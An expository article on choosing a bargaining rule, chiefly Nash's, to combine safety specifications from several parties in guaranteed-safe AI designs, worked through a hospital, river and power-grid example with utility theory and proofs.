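# Choosing a bargaining solution or welfare function to combine AI safety specifications

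## Safety specifications from many parties as a bargaining problem

A bargaining solution is a rule for choosing one outcome when several parties would all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. A welfare function serves a similar purpose by giving each outcome a single score, computed from how well each party does under it. The outcome with the highest score is chosen. Economists have studied bargaining rules since 1950, when the mathematician John Nash proposed the first modern one. The usual examples of bargaining are a firm and its workers dividing a profit, or two trading partners settling their terms.

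From 2022 onwards, some AI safety researchers took up these rules in their work towards AI systems that come with a mathematical proof of safety. A proof needs an exact statement of what counts as safe, and a hospital, a river authority and a power company will probably not write the same one. The researchers therefore need a way to turn these statements into one decision about how the AI acts.

### World model, specification and verifier

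*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* provides an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. Together they yield a numerical guarantee, for instance that the chance of a long blackout this summer is at most 5%.

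The world model has to come before any specification of physical safety. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of a British government research programme, points out that nobody can formally state "no one gets hurt" without a model that contains people and ways of hurting them. A specification that mentions only the AI's inputs and outputs can express a few useful properties, such as resistance to maliciously altered inputs, but not physical safety. His example of a specification limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have stayed unharmed had the AI done nothing.

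The verifier's proof is a certificate with enough supporting data for a very simple program to confirm the answer. People can check that program by hand, so a powerful and opaque AI can do the hard work of finding the proof without anyone having to trust the AI. Dalrymple also accepts weaker versions, in which the verifier estimates a probability by a method that provably converges on the right value. Both versions aim to cover more than testing can, because testers who find no problem in a finite list of inputs learn little about the inputs they left out. The guarantee Dalrymple wants holds for every starting condition in an infinite family.

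The proof holds only relative to the world model, though. If the modellers forgot that two power lines share a transformer, there can still be a blackout even though the proof is valid. Human experts therefore have to audit the model, and monitoring software has to compare it with incoming data once the AI is running. Whether anyone can build good enough models of messy environments is an open research question. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents formally analysable world models, learned by agents from experience, as a vision for the next generation of systems, though it cites early successes, including models learned with a measurable error.

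Even if the parties accept the world model, the proofs are sound, and the AI does what the specification requires, there is still the question of whose specification it is. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues hold that the criteria for acceptable risk "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". Dalrymple warns that a method for making AI obey arbitrary specifications can also be used to make it obey ones that some of the affected people had no say in. In *Safeguarded AI* (version 2.0, May 2026), the programme's current thesis, Ammann still lists combining preferences among the open challenges and asks for "quantitative bargaining solutions" that work even when information about people's attitudes to risk is incomplete.

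### When one policy cannot satisfy everyone

The simplest way to combine specifications is to join them with "and". Each party writes a *requirement*, a formal statement of what it wants to be true, or true with some probability, when the AI acts. The verifier then looks for an AI that meets every requirement. If the requirements concern unrelated things, or if every party asks for little, the verifier can find an acceptable AI this way without a theory of bargaining.

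Safety requirements can conflict when they draw on the same resource. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, studied this problem in a standard setting, where a controller chooses an action in each state and the action fixes the probabilities of the next state. In one example, a server has two clients, and each wants all its requests to be answered eventually. Raising the probability that this happens for one client may lower the probability for the other.

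Their smallest example has three actions and two targets. The first action reaches target 1 with probability 0.6 and never reaches target 2. The second reaches target 2 with probability 0.8 and never reaches target 1. The third reaches each target with probability 0.5. A client who cares only about target 1 wants the first action, a client who cares only about target 2 wants the second, and the third maximises the sum of the two probabilities. The controller can also randomise. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the first and third actions reaches target 1 with probability 0.55 and target 2 with probability 0.25.

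Etessami and colleagues found an algorithm for the joint question. Given the model and a threshold for each requirement, it decides whether any single strategy meets them all and, if so, produces one in time polynomial in the size of the model. In the three-action example, no strategy meets thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 together, but the controller still has to act. Someone must therefore accept a lower threshold, and the mathematics of verification provides no way to decide who.

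The same work shows that, at least for models of this kind, an algorithm can approximate the trade-off curve of best compromises to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. An exact list of those compromises can be impractically long, because even with two requirements, the number of corners on the curve can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of states. Choosing a point on the curve is a separate problem.

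### What a bargaining rule takes in and gives out

Treating this as a bargaining problem requires a few definitions. A *party* is a person, group or institution whose requirements count in the choice. A *policy* is a rule for how the AI acts after any sequence of events, with effects that the verifier can check against the world model. A *lottery* is a random choice between policies with stated probabilities, such as a coin toss between two controllers before the summer starts.

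Each party's *utility* is a number for how good an outcome is to that party. With two parties, every policy and every lottery gives a pair of utilities, which is a point on a plane. The *feasible set* is the set of points given by the available policies, meaning those the verifier has certified, and by lotteries over them. Because lotteries are included, if two points are feasible, so is every point on the straight line between them.

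The *disagreement point* is the pair of utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. For an AI system, the natural candidate is their utilities in the world without that system, which resembles the "do-nothing" baseline that Ammann uses to describe limits on harm. But if the parties expect that one of them would deploy its own AI if they failed to agree, the disagreement point is their utilities in that case. A party's *gain* is its utility minus its utility at the disagreement point.

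An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no feasible outcome is better for one party without being worse for another. The Pareto-optimal outcomes form the frontier, which is the outer edge of the feasible set.

A bargaining rule is then a function that takes the feasible set $S$ and the disagreement point $d$ and returns one point of $S$. The engineers deploy a policy or lottery that reaches that point. Some designs produce a set of permitted policies instead of a single one, but the inputs are the same. The pair $(S, d)$ contains no information about who the parties are, how they came to hold their requirements, or whether one of them caused the problem, so two disputes with the same $S$ and $d$ get the same answer. Anyone who thinks a hospital's claims should weigh more than a fish farm's has to build that into the utilities or add weights to the rule.

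### The hospital, the river and the grid

Dalrymple and Ammann both name balancing an electricity grid as an application. Suppose an AI is to control a regional grid over one summer. Party A, a hospital operator, requires that no long outage occur. Party B, a river authority, requires that the river's temperature stay under a limit. Many of the region's power stations use river water for cooling and return it warmer. Running them hard in a heatwave reduces the chance of an outage but makes the river more likely to exceed its temperature limit.

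The figures below are invented, but the conflict is real. Noll (2026), in *When extreme heat threatens Europe's nuclear power*, reports that on 13 July 2026 heat restrictions affected eight French reactors with a combined capacity of 6.3 gigawatts and took two of them completely offline. Reactors usually cut output in the heat to comply with legal temperature limits, which protect fish and other aquatic animals, since warm water holds less oxygen. In critical situations the French authorities occasionally grant exemptions so that the state power company can produce more, and they monitor the water more closely while the exemptions last. France had enough reserves throughout the 2026 heatwaves, so the hospital in the example faces a greater risk to its power supply than any French hospital did. Still, each exemption trades some protection of the river for a more secure power supply, and an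 official decides how much.

Without the AI, A's requirement holds with probability 0.85 and B's with probability 0.90. The verifier has certified three policies. Policy P uses all of the AI's skill to prevent outages and leaves the river no safer than before. Policy R does the reverse. Policy Q is a compromise that shifts load and storage to reduce both risks.

| | A: no long outage | B: river under the limit | Gain of A | Gain of B |
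|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (disagreement) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy P | 0.95 | 0.90 | 10 | 0 |
| Policy Q | 0.91 | 0.935 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Policy R | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0 | 5 |

The gains are in percentage points because, for now, each party's utility is the probability that its requirement holds. The example also treats those probabilities as exact, but a real certificate would often establish only a lower bound, such as a probability of at least 0.95. The parties would then be bargaining over the proven bounds, and a party whose requirement is hard to prove strong bounds for would seem to gain less than it really does.

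If A and B both insist on 0.95, no policy satisfies both. P meets A's demand and R meets B's, but each gives the other party only what it would have without the AI.

Lotteries add options. An even chance of P or Q gives A a probability of 0.93 and B a probability of 0.9175, which are gains of 8 and 1.75. An even chance of Q or R gives gains of 3 and 4.25. An even chance of P or R, perhaps the first compromise two deadlocked parties would think of, gives gains of 5 and 2.5, which is worse for both than Q.

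Plot A's gain along the horizontal axis and B's gain up the vertical one. The feasible set is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), P (10, 0), Q (6, 3.5) and R (0, 5). Its frontier consists of two straight pieces that meet at Q. With $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the two gains,

$$g_B = 5 - \tfrac{1}{4}\,g_A \quad \text{from R to Q } (0 \le g_A \le 6),$$

$$g_B = \tfrac{7}{8}\,(10 - g_A) \quad \text{from Q to P } (6 \le g_A \le 10).$$

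The slope of the frontier is how much the river authority loses for each percentage point the hospital gains. The loss is a quarter of a point from R to Q and seven eighths of a point beyond Q. The frontier bends at Q because the ways of helping the hospital with little loss to the river authority run out there.

Pareto-optimality rules out doing without the AI, the coin toss between P and R, and every other point inside the figure. It leaves the whole line from R through Q to P, including the two ends, where one party gets everything the AI has to offer and the other gets nothing. The rates at which one party's safety can be traded for the other's along this line don't settle the choice either. Giving up a quarter of a point of river safety for a full point of hospital safety seems like a good trade only to someone who already believes that a point for A and a point for B are worth about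 the same. Both columns of the table are percentages, but that alone doesn't make them comparable, since a long hospital outage can kill patients and an overheated river can kill most of its fish.

The parties still have to choose which point on the line R–Q–P the AI should aim for. They first need to know whether probabilities like these can serve as utilities, and how to handle requirements that are not simply met or broken. They can then apply the candidate rules to the grid: Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the egalitarian rule and the utilitarian sum. Choosing among these raises the question of which comparisons between A and B each rule relies on, and that question leads to Arrow's theorem on collective choice. Moving from two parties to millions creates further difficulties.

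The theory makes it easier to judge why the Open Agency Architecture, Dalrymple's earlier design for AI under formal guarantees, named Nash bargaining in particular, and how a society might decide which policies to accept. Experiments on what people consider fair offer evidence about whether they would accept the result, and philosophers have applied the same rules to disagreements between moral theories. The hardest problem may be that A and B, who cannot agree on a policy, have no obvious reason to agree on a rule for choosing one, and any recommendation has to address this first.

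## Turning safety requirements into utilities

The grid example used the probability that a requirement holds as the party's utility. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* formally defines a safety specification as any function that takes a policy and a world model and returns a value between 0 and 1. That value could be a probability, a weighted score, a pass or fail, or a measure of how far the AI stayed from a limit. Some of these can't be used in a bargaining rule without changes.

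A bargaining rule needs *cardinal utilities*, numbers whose differences express strength of preference. Only their zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Because the feasible set includes lotteries, a score qualifies only if a fair coin toss between any two policies scores the average of the two policies' scores. If it doesn't, the straight lines in the grid's diagram are in the wrong place.

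### Requirements that either hold or fail

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out under what conditions a party has such a utility. Abram Demski lists their four axioms in an explainer for AI alignment researchers. Completeness means the party can rank any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it also ranks X above Z. Continuity means that some lottery between X and Z is then exactly as good as Y. Independence means that replacing one part of a lottery with something better makes the whole lottery better. A party that satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by their average utility.

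Suppose the hospital operator, party A, cares only about whether a long outage happens. There are then two outcomes, with utility $u_1$ if the requirement holds and a lower utility $u_0$ if it fails. A policy under which the requirement holds with probability $p$ has the average utility

$$U = p\,u_1 + (1-p)\,u_0 = u_0 + (u_1 - u_0)\,p = a + b\,p, \qquad b > 0.$$

The zero and unit of A's utility scale are arbitrary, so we can set $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, which makes the utility equal to the probability. Setting $b = 100$ instead gives the percentage points used in the grid. The formula doesn't determine whether one of A's points can be compared with one of B's.

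A's attitude to risk doesn't affect how A ranks policies, because A's requirement has only two outcomes, met or not met. A risk-averse person takes £50 for certain over an even chance of £100 or nothing because the utility of £50 is more than halfway between the utilities of nothing and £100. A has no such middle outcome, so a timid hospital operator and a reckless one with the same requirement would rank all policies identically. Economists use this fact in bargaining experiments by having people bargain over their chances of winning a fixed prize. Incomplete information about risk attitudes, which concerns the Safeguarded AI programme, is therefore not a problem for specifications like A's, although the Nash solution can otherwise depend on how much each party dislikes risk.

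The assumption that A cares only about whether a long outage occurs is strong, though. A real hospital operator would mind whether an outage lasted nine hours or nine days. The period matters too. If the AI runs the grid for ten summers and A cares how many of them have a long outage, there are eleven possible outcomes, from none to ten, and A's attitude to risk matters again. It stops mattering if A's requirement is that no long outage occurs in the whole decade.

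Some people would pay more to raise the probability $p$ from 0.99 to 1 than from 0.50 to 0.51. With only two outcomes, this preference violates the independence axiom and is not a form of risk aversion, so $a + b\,p$ does not describe them correctly.

### Several requirements from one party

Suppose A also wants the voltage to stay steady all summer, because its scanners shut down when the voltage fluctuates. There are now four outcomes, and A has to give each a number.

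| | Both hold | Only "no long outage" holds | Only "steady voltage" holds | Neither holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined with "and" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted 3 to 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

Both rows pass the coin-toss test, as would any other four numbers, because A's utility is still an average over outcomes. But the verifier has to supply different information for each row. Joining the requirements with "and" makes A's utility the probability that both hold in the same summer. The separate probabilities don't determine this joint probability. If each requirement holds with probability 0.90, the probability that both hold can be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.90, so the verifier has to check the joined requirement as a single statement. Etessami and colleagues answered a different question, in which each requirement has its own threshold.

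With weights, the verifier needs only the separate probabilities. Using weights assumes that steady voltage is worth as much in a summer with a long outage as in one without. If A disagrees, it can change the two middle numbers, but then the verifier needs the joint probabilities again.

If A gives one requirement strict priority over another, no single number represents A's preferences, because they violate continuity. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests specifying a self-driving car's behaviour with a "rulebook", a set of rules in which some have this kind of priority over others. Suppose A gives "no long outage" strict priority over "steady voltage". A then ranks "both hold" above "only no outage", and that above "neither". Continuity requires some lottery between the best and the worst of these to be exactly as good as the middle one. But any such lottery carries some chance of an outage,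 which A refuses to accept for any amount of steady voltage. A rulebook can also leave two rules unranked, which may violate completeness too.

Engineers who still want a utility can replace the priority with a large weight. At 1,000 to 1, raising the probability of steady voltage by 100 percentage points is worth as much as lowering the probability of an outage by 0.1 percentage points. A may dislike having any exchange rate, but under strict priority, a policy that cut the outage risk by one in a billion would win even if it wrecked the scanners every summer.

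### Thresholds, and whether a lottery can meet them

Many safety requirements include a numerical threshold, such as "no long outage, with probability at least 0.999". Engineers in aviation and nuclear energy use curves of such thresholds, which relate the number of deaths in an accident to how often accidents that bad may happen. In a 2024 funding call, the Safeguarded AI programme sought to adapt these curves to high-stakes AI.

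If A cares only whether the requirement holds with probability at least 0.999, its utility is a step function, equal to 0 below 0.999 and 1 from there up. A fair coin toss between a policy that meets the requirement with probability 0.9999 and one that meets it with probability 0.99 meets it with probability 0.99495. The lottery therefore scores 0, although the two policies' scores average one half. A's preferences also violate independence. If both sides of the coin lead to the 0.99 policy, switching one side to the 0.9999 policy doesn't make A better off, even though A prefers the 0.9999 policy.

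A could apply the figure to whichever policy the coin selects. The coin toss then scores one half, and the step passes the test. But this counts an even chance of an unacceptable policy as half a success, and hardly anyone means that by "at least 0.999". It makes more sense to treat the threshold as a constraint that removes options before the bargaining starts, and to use the utilities to rank the rest. Someone still has to decide whether the constraint applies to the lottery as a whole or to every policy in it. An even lottery between policies at 0.9999 and 0.9985 averages 0.9992, so it passes as a whole, but there is a one-half chance that the grid would run on a policy that fails.

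On the grid, suppose A insists on at least 0.90, which policy R alone does not meet. If only the lottery as a whole has to comply, the parties can draw Q with probability 5/6 and R with probability 1/6. A then gets exactly 0.90 and B gains 3.75 points. If every policy has to comply, R is excluded and B can gain at most 3.5 points, from Q.

The argument for judging the lottery is that, before the draw, a patient faces the same risk whether it comes from the weather or from a coin. Dalrymple, writing as davidad, assumed lotteries in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), in which a "bargaining solver" selects a solution using random numbers from a source that anyone can verify. After the draw, however, a single policy is running and everyone knows which one. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) found no reason to exclude randomness in most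 applications, but noted that tossing a coin may be an inappropriate way to choose a patient's treatment. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (2019) adds the example of product design, since all copies of a product should have the same design.

A ban on lotteries over policies also has to cover policies that randomise their own actions, for example by tossing a coin on the first day and then following P or R. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) notes that in Markov decision processes, the standard setting that Etessami and colleagues used, each can reproduce the other's behaviour, at least when the controller's memory is unlimited.

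Using several objectives also has drawbacks. With a single objective, randomness can't improve on the best deterministic policy, but with several, it can reach combinations of values that no deterministic policy reaches, as *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) illustrates. The computation can get harder too. *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* shows that finding the best policies that use neither randomness nor memory is NP-complete even for two objectives, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

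For requirements about rare disasters, it is safer to read the threshold as applying to every policy in the lottery. Lotteries among the policies that pass are still allowed. In the grid example, B loses a quarter of a point under this reading, and nobody runs a controller that fails A's requirement.

### Capped scores

Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) proposes capping the score that the AI maximises at a reasonable probability, such as 98%, because in an uncertain world an AI can always make success a little more probable by gaining more power. Above the cap, extra power no longer improves the score. He also wants the underlying measure to be either binary or bounded at both ends. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise rules out unbounded measures, because an AI that can satisfy its specification completely has no incentive to go further.

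A capped score, $\min(p, 0.98)$, fails the coin-toss test. A fair coin toss between policies at 0.999 and 0.96 gives a probability of 0.9795, which is below the cap, so the lottery scores 0.9795. To pass, it would have to score the average of the two policies' scores, 0.98 and 0.96, which is 0.97. The test fails because the cap is a restraint on the AI and doesn't describe what A wants. A still prefers 0.999 to 0.98, so using capped scores in a bargaining rule means deliberately ignoring some of the parties' preferences.

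A cap affects how much A and B each get. Suppose the designers cap A's probability at 0.94, a gain of 9 points. Going further lowers B's score and adds nothing to A's, so the frontier ends at (9, 0.875) instead of at P. Any rule that picks a Pareto-optimal point will then give B at least 0.875 points, whereas without the cap B could get nothing. A cap must also be above any threshold for the same requirement. If A needs 0.999 and the score stops rising at 0.98, the AI has no incentive to look for a policy that A can accept.

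### Degrees of satisfaction

The requirement "the river stays under 28 °C" is met in a summer that peaks at 27.9 °C and violated in one that peaks at 28.1 °C, though the difference would barely affect the fish. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, offers a finer measure called the *robustness degree*. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard definition. The value of a basic condition such as "temperature at most 28 °C" is the distance to the limit, positive if the condition holds and negative if it doesn't. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest value over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest. For the river, the robustness degree is 28 minus the summer's peak, so it is 0.8 for a peak of 27.2 °C and −1.5 for a peak of 29.5 °C.

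Average robustness passes the coin-toss test, but it may still not be B's utility, because it averages distances and B may not care about distances. Because "always" keeps only the worst moment, one hour at 29 °C gets the same value as three weeks at 29 °C. Bartocci and colleagues stress that the choice of function behind each basic condition is part of the requirement. For example, cubing the distance to the limit changes the robustness values without changing any true-or-false verdict.

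Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* that units are another difficulty. If a requirement combines a temperature with the length of an outage, taking the smaller of the two values means comparing degrees with hours. They suggest rescaling each quantity by its known operating range. That removes the units, but whoever chooses the ranges also decides how many degrees count for as much as an hour.

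Average robustness and the probability of success can also rank policies differently. Suppose the limit is 28 °C and, under one policy, the river peaks at 28.1 °C in nine summers out of ten and at 22 °C in the tenth. This policy breaks the limit 90% of the time, but its average robustness is 0.51. A policy that always keeps the peak at 27.6 °C never breaks the limit, but its average robustness is only 0.4. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) treats maximising the probability of success and maximising average robustness as separate problems, whose solutions achieve the same probability of success only in some special systems. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) also treats the two objectives separately.

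Robustness carries information that a probability leaves out. Bartocci and colleagues simulated a chemical system that settles at either a high or a low number of molecules. They required the number to soon stay above 300, and it did in about 46% of runs. A system that hovered around 300 could have the same probability, but here the average robustness was about +170 in the runs that succeeded and −240 in those that failed, which shows the two separate states. Robustness also helps when no policy can meet a requirement. Every policy then has probability 0, so a party with a binary utility has nothing to bargain for, but average robustness is still highest for the policy that comes closest.

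*Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) replaces the average with measures of risk. One common risk measure is the average over the worst 5% of cases. It may suit a cautious regulator, but it generally fails the coin-toss test, because the worst 5% of a lottery's cases need not come equally from its two policies.

A more reliable way to get a graded utility is to ask the party. We can assign utility 1 to a 24 °C peak and 0 to a 32 °C peak, then ask B what probability of getting 24 °C, with 32 °C otherwise, would be as good as a certain 28 °C. If B answers 0.7, then 28 °C has utility 0.7. The continuity axiom guarantees that such a probability exists. Repeating the question for other temperatures traces B's whole utility curve, and the verifier can then bound its average. With more than two outcomes, the curve also reflects B's attitude to risk.

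### Worst cases over a set of world models

The probabilities so far came from one world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also allows a model that gives a set of probability distributions, for cases where nobody can defend a single one. In the Open Agency Architecture, a policy must meet its specification under every model in the set. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), describe this as calculating the worst-case expected value. A party's score for a policy is then the lowest probability any model gives.

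Lotteries over policies can improve this score. Suppose policy S has probability 0.95 of meeting the requirement under a model with little wind and 0.85 under a model with little rain, and policy T has the reverse. Each has a worst case of 0.85. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives 0.90 under both models, so the lottery's worst case is 0.90. Engineers who interpolate linearly between the worst-case scores of single policies will miss this gain, so they should compute the worst case for each lottery directly. The 0.90 applies only before the coin is flipped, so if the guarantee has to hold for the policy actually drawn, the worst case is still 0.85.

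Calculating gains requires similar care. Suppose A's requirement holds without the AI with probability 0.90 in a cool summer and 0.80 in a hot one, and a policy raises these to 0.94 and 0.88. Subtracting one worst case from the other gives a gain of 8 points, but the gain in a cool summer is only 4 points, which is all A can count on. Also, if windless summers are worst for A and hot ones are worst for B, the set may contain no model in which both worst-case scores occur in the same summer.

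### When the proof is weaker than the truth

In a comment on his 2023 list, Dalrymple accepted that certified bounds might be too loose (too far from the true probabilities) to justify confidence in a policy. The policy would then not be deployed, and the failure would be "a flop rather than a foom", meaning a useless AI rather than a runaway one. With several parties, a loose bound might instead change which policy is chosen, and the AI would be deployed with that policy.

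Suppose the river is hard to reason about, and the proof for policy Q on the grid certifies a probability of at least 0.915 when the true figure is 0.935. This gives B only 1.5 of its 3.5 points, so Q enters the bargaining problem as (6, 1.5) instead of (6, 3.5). The straight line from R to P passes through (6, 2), so a lottery that picks P 60% of the time and R otherwise seems to be as good for A and better for B. Q drops off the frontier, so no rule that picks a Pareto-optimal point will choose it. The Nash solution, the point with the largest product of gains, becomes an even coin toss between P and R, at (5, 2.5). Both parties do worse than they would have at Q, even though every certificate is correct.

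If the verifier also proves only a lower bound for the baseline, the world without the AI, the disagreement point can be too low, which makes every policy's gain look too large. The parties can rely on a gain calculated as a lower bound for the policy minus an upper bound for the baseline.

If the result is a coin toss between two extremes even though someone has designed a compromise, the practitioner should look more closely at the proofs. They can simulate Q many times in the same world model and count how often B's requirement holds. *SENTIL* (2026), a tool for checking systems as they run, makes this kind of estimate from sampled behaviour and gives a confidence interval. With 10,000 simulated summers, the 95% interval for B at Q would run from about 0.930 to 0.940, well above the certified 0.915. If the certificate covers a set of models, the simulation has to use the one that is worst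 for B. Otherwise, the certified value may be lower because it allows for worse models, not because the proof is weak.

The practitioner then runs the bargaining rule again with the simulated values. If the chosen policy stays the same, the loose bound does not affect the choice. Otherwise, the practitioner knows which proof to improve and by how much. Here Q returns to the frontier once the certificate for B exceeds 0.92, and it becomes the Nash solution at 0.925, which is still one percentage point below the true value.

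If nobody can find a better proof, the parties could bargain over the estimates and keep the certificates as a floor. Q's certificates, at 0.91 for A and 0.915 for B, still show that both do better than without the AI. The parties give up a guarantee on the exact size of their gains and get a policy that is probably better for both. Bargaining over estimates works for probabilities around 0.9, but it is much harder for rare disasters. If a failure happens once in a million summers, ten million simulated summers will contain about ten failures, which is barely enough to distinguish one policy from another twice as dangerous.

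## Nash bargaining

The hospital operator and the river authority now have utilities, and the world without the AI is their disagreement point, so Nash's rule can pick a policy for them. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who could cooperate in several ways and asked how much each should expect to gain. He assumed that both are rational, know each other's preferences in full, and are equally skilled at bargaining. He allowed lotteries over outcomes and set both utilities to zero if the two don't cooperate, so each person's utility measures their gain from cooperating.

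In one of Nash's examples, his solution has Bill give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill keeps his box, and Jack keeps his hat. With the utilities Nash made up for them, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The units are arbitrary, so the gains don't show that Bill got the better deal. If Nash had measured Jack's utility in units a tenth as large, Jack would have gained 50 from the same swap.

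### Four axioms and a formula

Nash listed properties that a reasonable rule should have and proved that only one rule has them all. Modern accounts list four.

One of Nash's axioms is that the rule always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome. Another, symmetry, requires the parties to gain equally if the feasible set is unchanged when they swap places. Nash took symmetry to express equal bargaining skill. A simpler justification for an AI's specification is that a symmetric feasible set provides no reason to favour either party.

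Scale invariance means that changing the zero or unit of one party's utility doesn't change which policy the rule picks. Nash built this into his utilities, and later authors state it as an axiom. The last property, Nash's independence axiom, means that if the rule picks an outcome from a set and some of the other outcomes become unavailable, it still picks the same outcome. Economists call this "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a name they also use for a different condition in Arrow's theorem.

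The one rule with all four properties picks the outcome with the largest product of gains. For $n$ parties with gains $g_1, \dots, g_n$, it solves

$$\max_{g \in S}\; g_1 \times g_2 \times \cdots \times g_n .$$

On the grid, the product of the gains between R and Q is $g_A(5 - g_A/4)$. This peaks at $g_A = 10$, but this piece of the frontier ends at Q, where $g_A = 6$, so Q is its best point. Between Q and P the product is $\tfrac{7}{8}g_A(10 - g_A)$, which peaks at $g_A = 5$ and falls from Q onward, so Q is the best point here too. The Nash solution is therefore Q, with gains of 6 and 3.5 and a product of 21. An even chance of P or Q has a product of 14, and P and R each have a product of 0 because one party gains nothing.

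Engineers have to subtract the disagreement point before multiplying. Multiplying the raw probabilities gives about 0.851 for Q and 0.855 for P, the highest product on the frontier. At P, the river authority would get exactly what it would have had without the AI.

### The proof, step by step

Nash proved that any rule with the four properties picks the point with the largest product. The grid can illustrate each step of the proof.

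We first rescale the utilities so that Q becomes (1, 1), dividing A's gains by 6 and B's by 3.5. This moves P to about (1.67, 0) and R to about (0, 1.43). By scale invariance, the rescaling doesn't affect which policy the rule picks.

Second, draw the line on which the two gains add up to 2. It passes through (1, 1), and no feasible point lies above it. To see why, suppose there were a feasible point $(z_1, z_2)$ with a sum above 2. A lottery with a small probability $t$ of that point, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have the product

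$$\bigl(1 + t(z_1 - 1)\bigr)\bigl(1 + t(z_2 - 1)\bigr) = 1 + t\,(z_1 + z_2 - 2) + t^2 (z_1 - 1)(z_2 - 1).$$

For small enough $t$, the last term is negligible and the product exceeds 1. But (1, 1) has the largest product in the set, so no such point exists.

The third step enlarges the feasible set to the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Nash used a large square with one side on the line, but the triangle is enough when no policy leaves a party worse off than at disagreement. The triangle is symmetric, so the rule must give both parties equal gains, and the only Pareto-optimal point with equal gains is (1, 1).

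The last step shrinks the triangle back to the original set, which still contains (1, 1), so by the independence axiom the rule still picks that point. Undoing the rescaling gives Q. The same steps work for any convex feasible set, and with more than two parties the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

The rescaled picture also illustrates a result that *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution* (de Clippel, 2004) credits to the economist John Harsanyi. At (1, 1) the parties' gains are equal and their sum is as large as possible. The Nash solution is the only outcome that has both properties under some choice of units. On the grid, those units make one point for the river authority count as much as about 1.7 points for the hospital. The calculation produces this exchange rate, so nobody has to supply it.

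### Logarithms and weights

In practice it is easier to maximise the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which has its maximum at the same point:

$$\max_{g \in S}\; \ln g_1 + \ln g_2 + \cdots + \ln g_n .$$

This is a convex optimisation problem, so a solver can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best. Ebadian, Freeman and Shah (2024) note in *Harm Ratio* that standard methods can get as close to the solution as desired in polynomial time if a manageable number of linear constraints describes the feasible set. The engineers don't need a list of the frontier's corners, which can be impractically long.

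*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) bases its learning algorithms on the sum of the logarithms of each agent's average return, because maximising total reward can produce very unequal results. Averaging the logarithms instead would give a different rule. For example, an even chance of P or R gives average gains of 5 and 2.5, whose logarithms are finite, but B gains nothing under P, so the average of B's logarithms is minus infinity. The sequential version of the objective also has no disagreement point, so to use it for the grid, one must first subtract each agent's disagreement payoff from its average return.

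Some parties may deserve more weight than others. The *weighted Nash solution* maximises $\sum_i w_i \ln g_i$, where $g_i$ is party $i$'s gain and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) shows how this form follows from the axioms without symmetry. Changing a party's unit adds the same constant to the logarithm of each of its gains. A scale-invariant ranking of outcomes can therefore depend only on differences between logarithms. If the ranking is also continuous and respects Pareto-optimality, it must order outcomes by a weighted sum of the logarithms. Adding symmetry makes the weights equal.

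On the grid, Q remains the solution for any hospital weight between 0.3 and 0.6, so the parties don't have to agree on an exact weight within that range. At a weight of two thirds, the rule picks Q with probability 5/6 and P otherwise, for gains of about 6.67 and 2.92. At one quarter, it picks Q with probability 5/6 and R otherwise, for gains of 5 and 3.75.

If the parties can't agree on the weights, the rule can return a set of outcomes. In one version that Nakada and Nakamura describe, an outcome is ruled out only if another one beats it under every weighting on a list. If the list runs from one quarter to two thirds, the permitted outcomes on the grid are the part of the frontier between the lotteries for those two weights, which includes Q. This suits designs that certify a set of permitted policies, although someone still has to choose which weightings to list.

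### What each party is guaranteed

Suppose $x$ is the Nash solution and $y$ is any other feasible outcome. Moving a small step from $x$ towards $y$ can't raise the sum of logarithms, so its slope in that direction is at most zero:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{y_i - x_i}{x_i} \le 0, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{y_i}{x_i} \le 1 .$$

If we divide each party's gain under any alternative by its gain under the Nash solution, the average of these ratios is at most 1. Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) used this criterion, called *proportional fairness*, in *Rate control in communication networks* to analyse how a network shares its capacity between users. Conversely, Ebadian and colleagues show that any outcome that meets this criterion against every alternative is a Nash solution.

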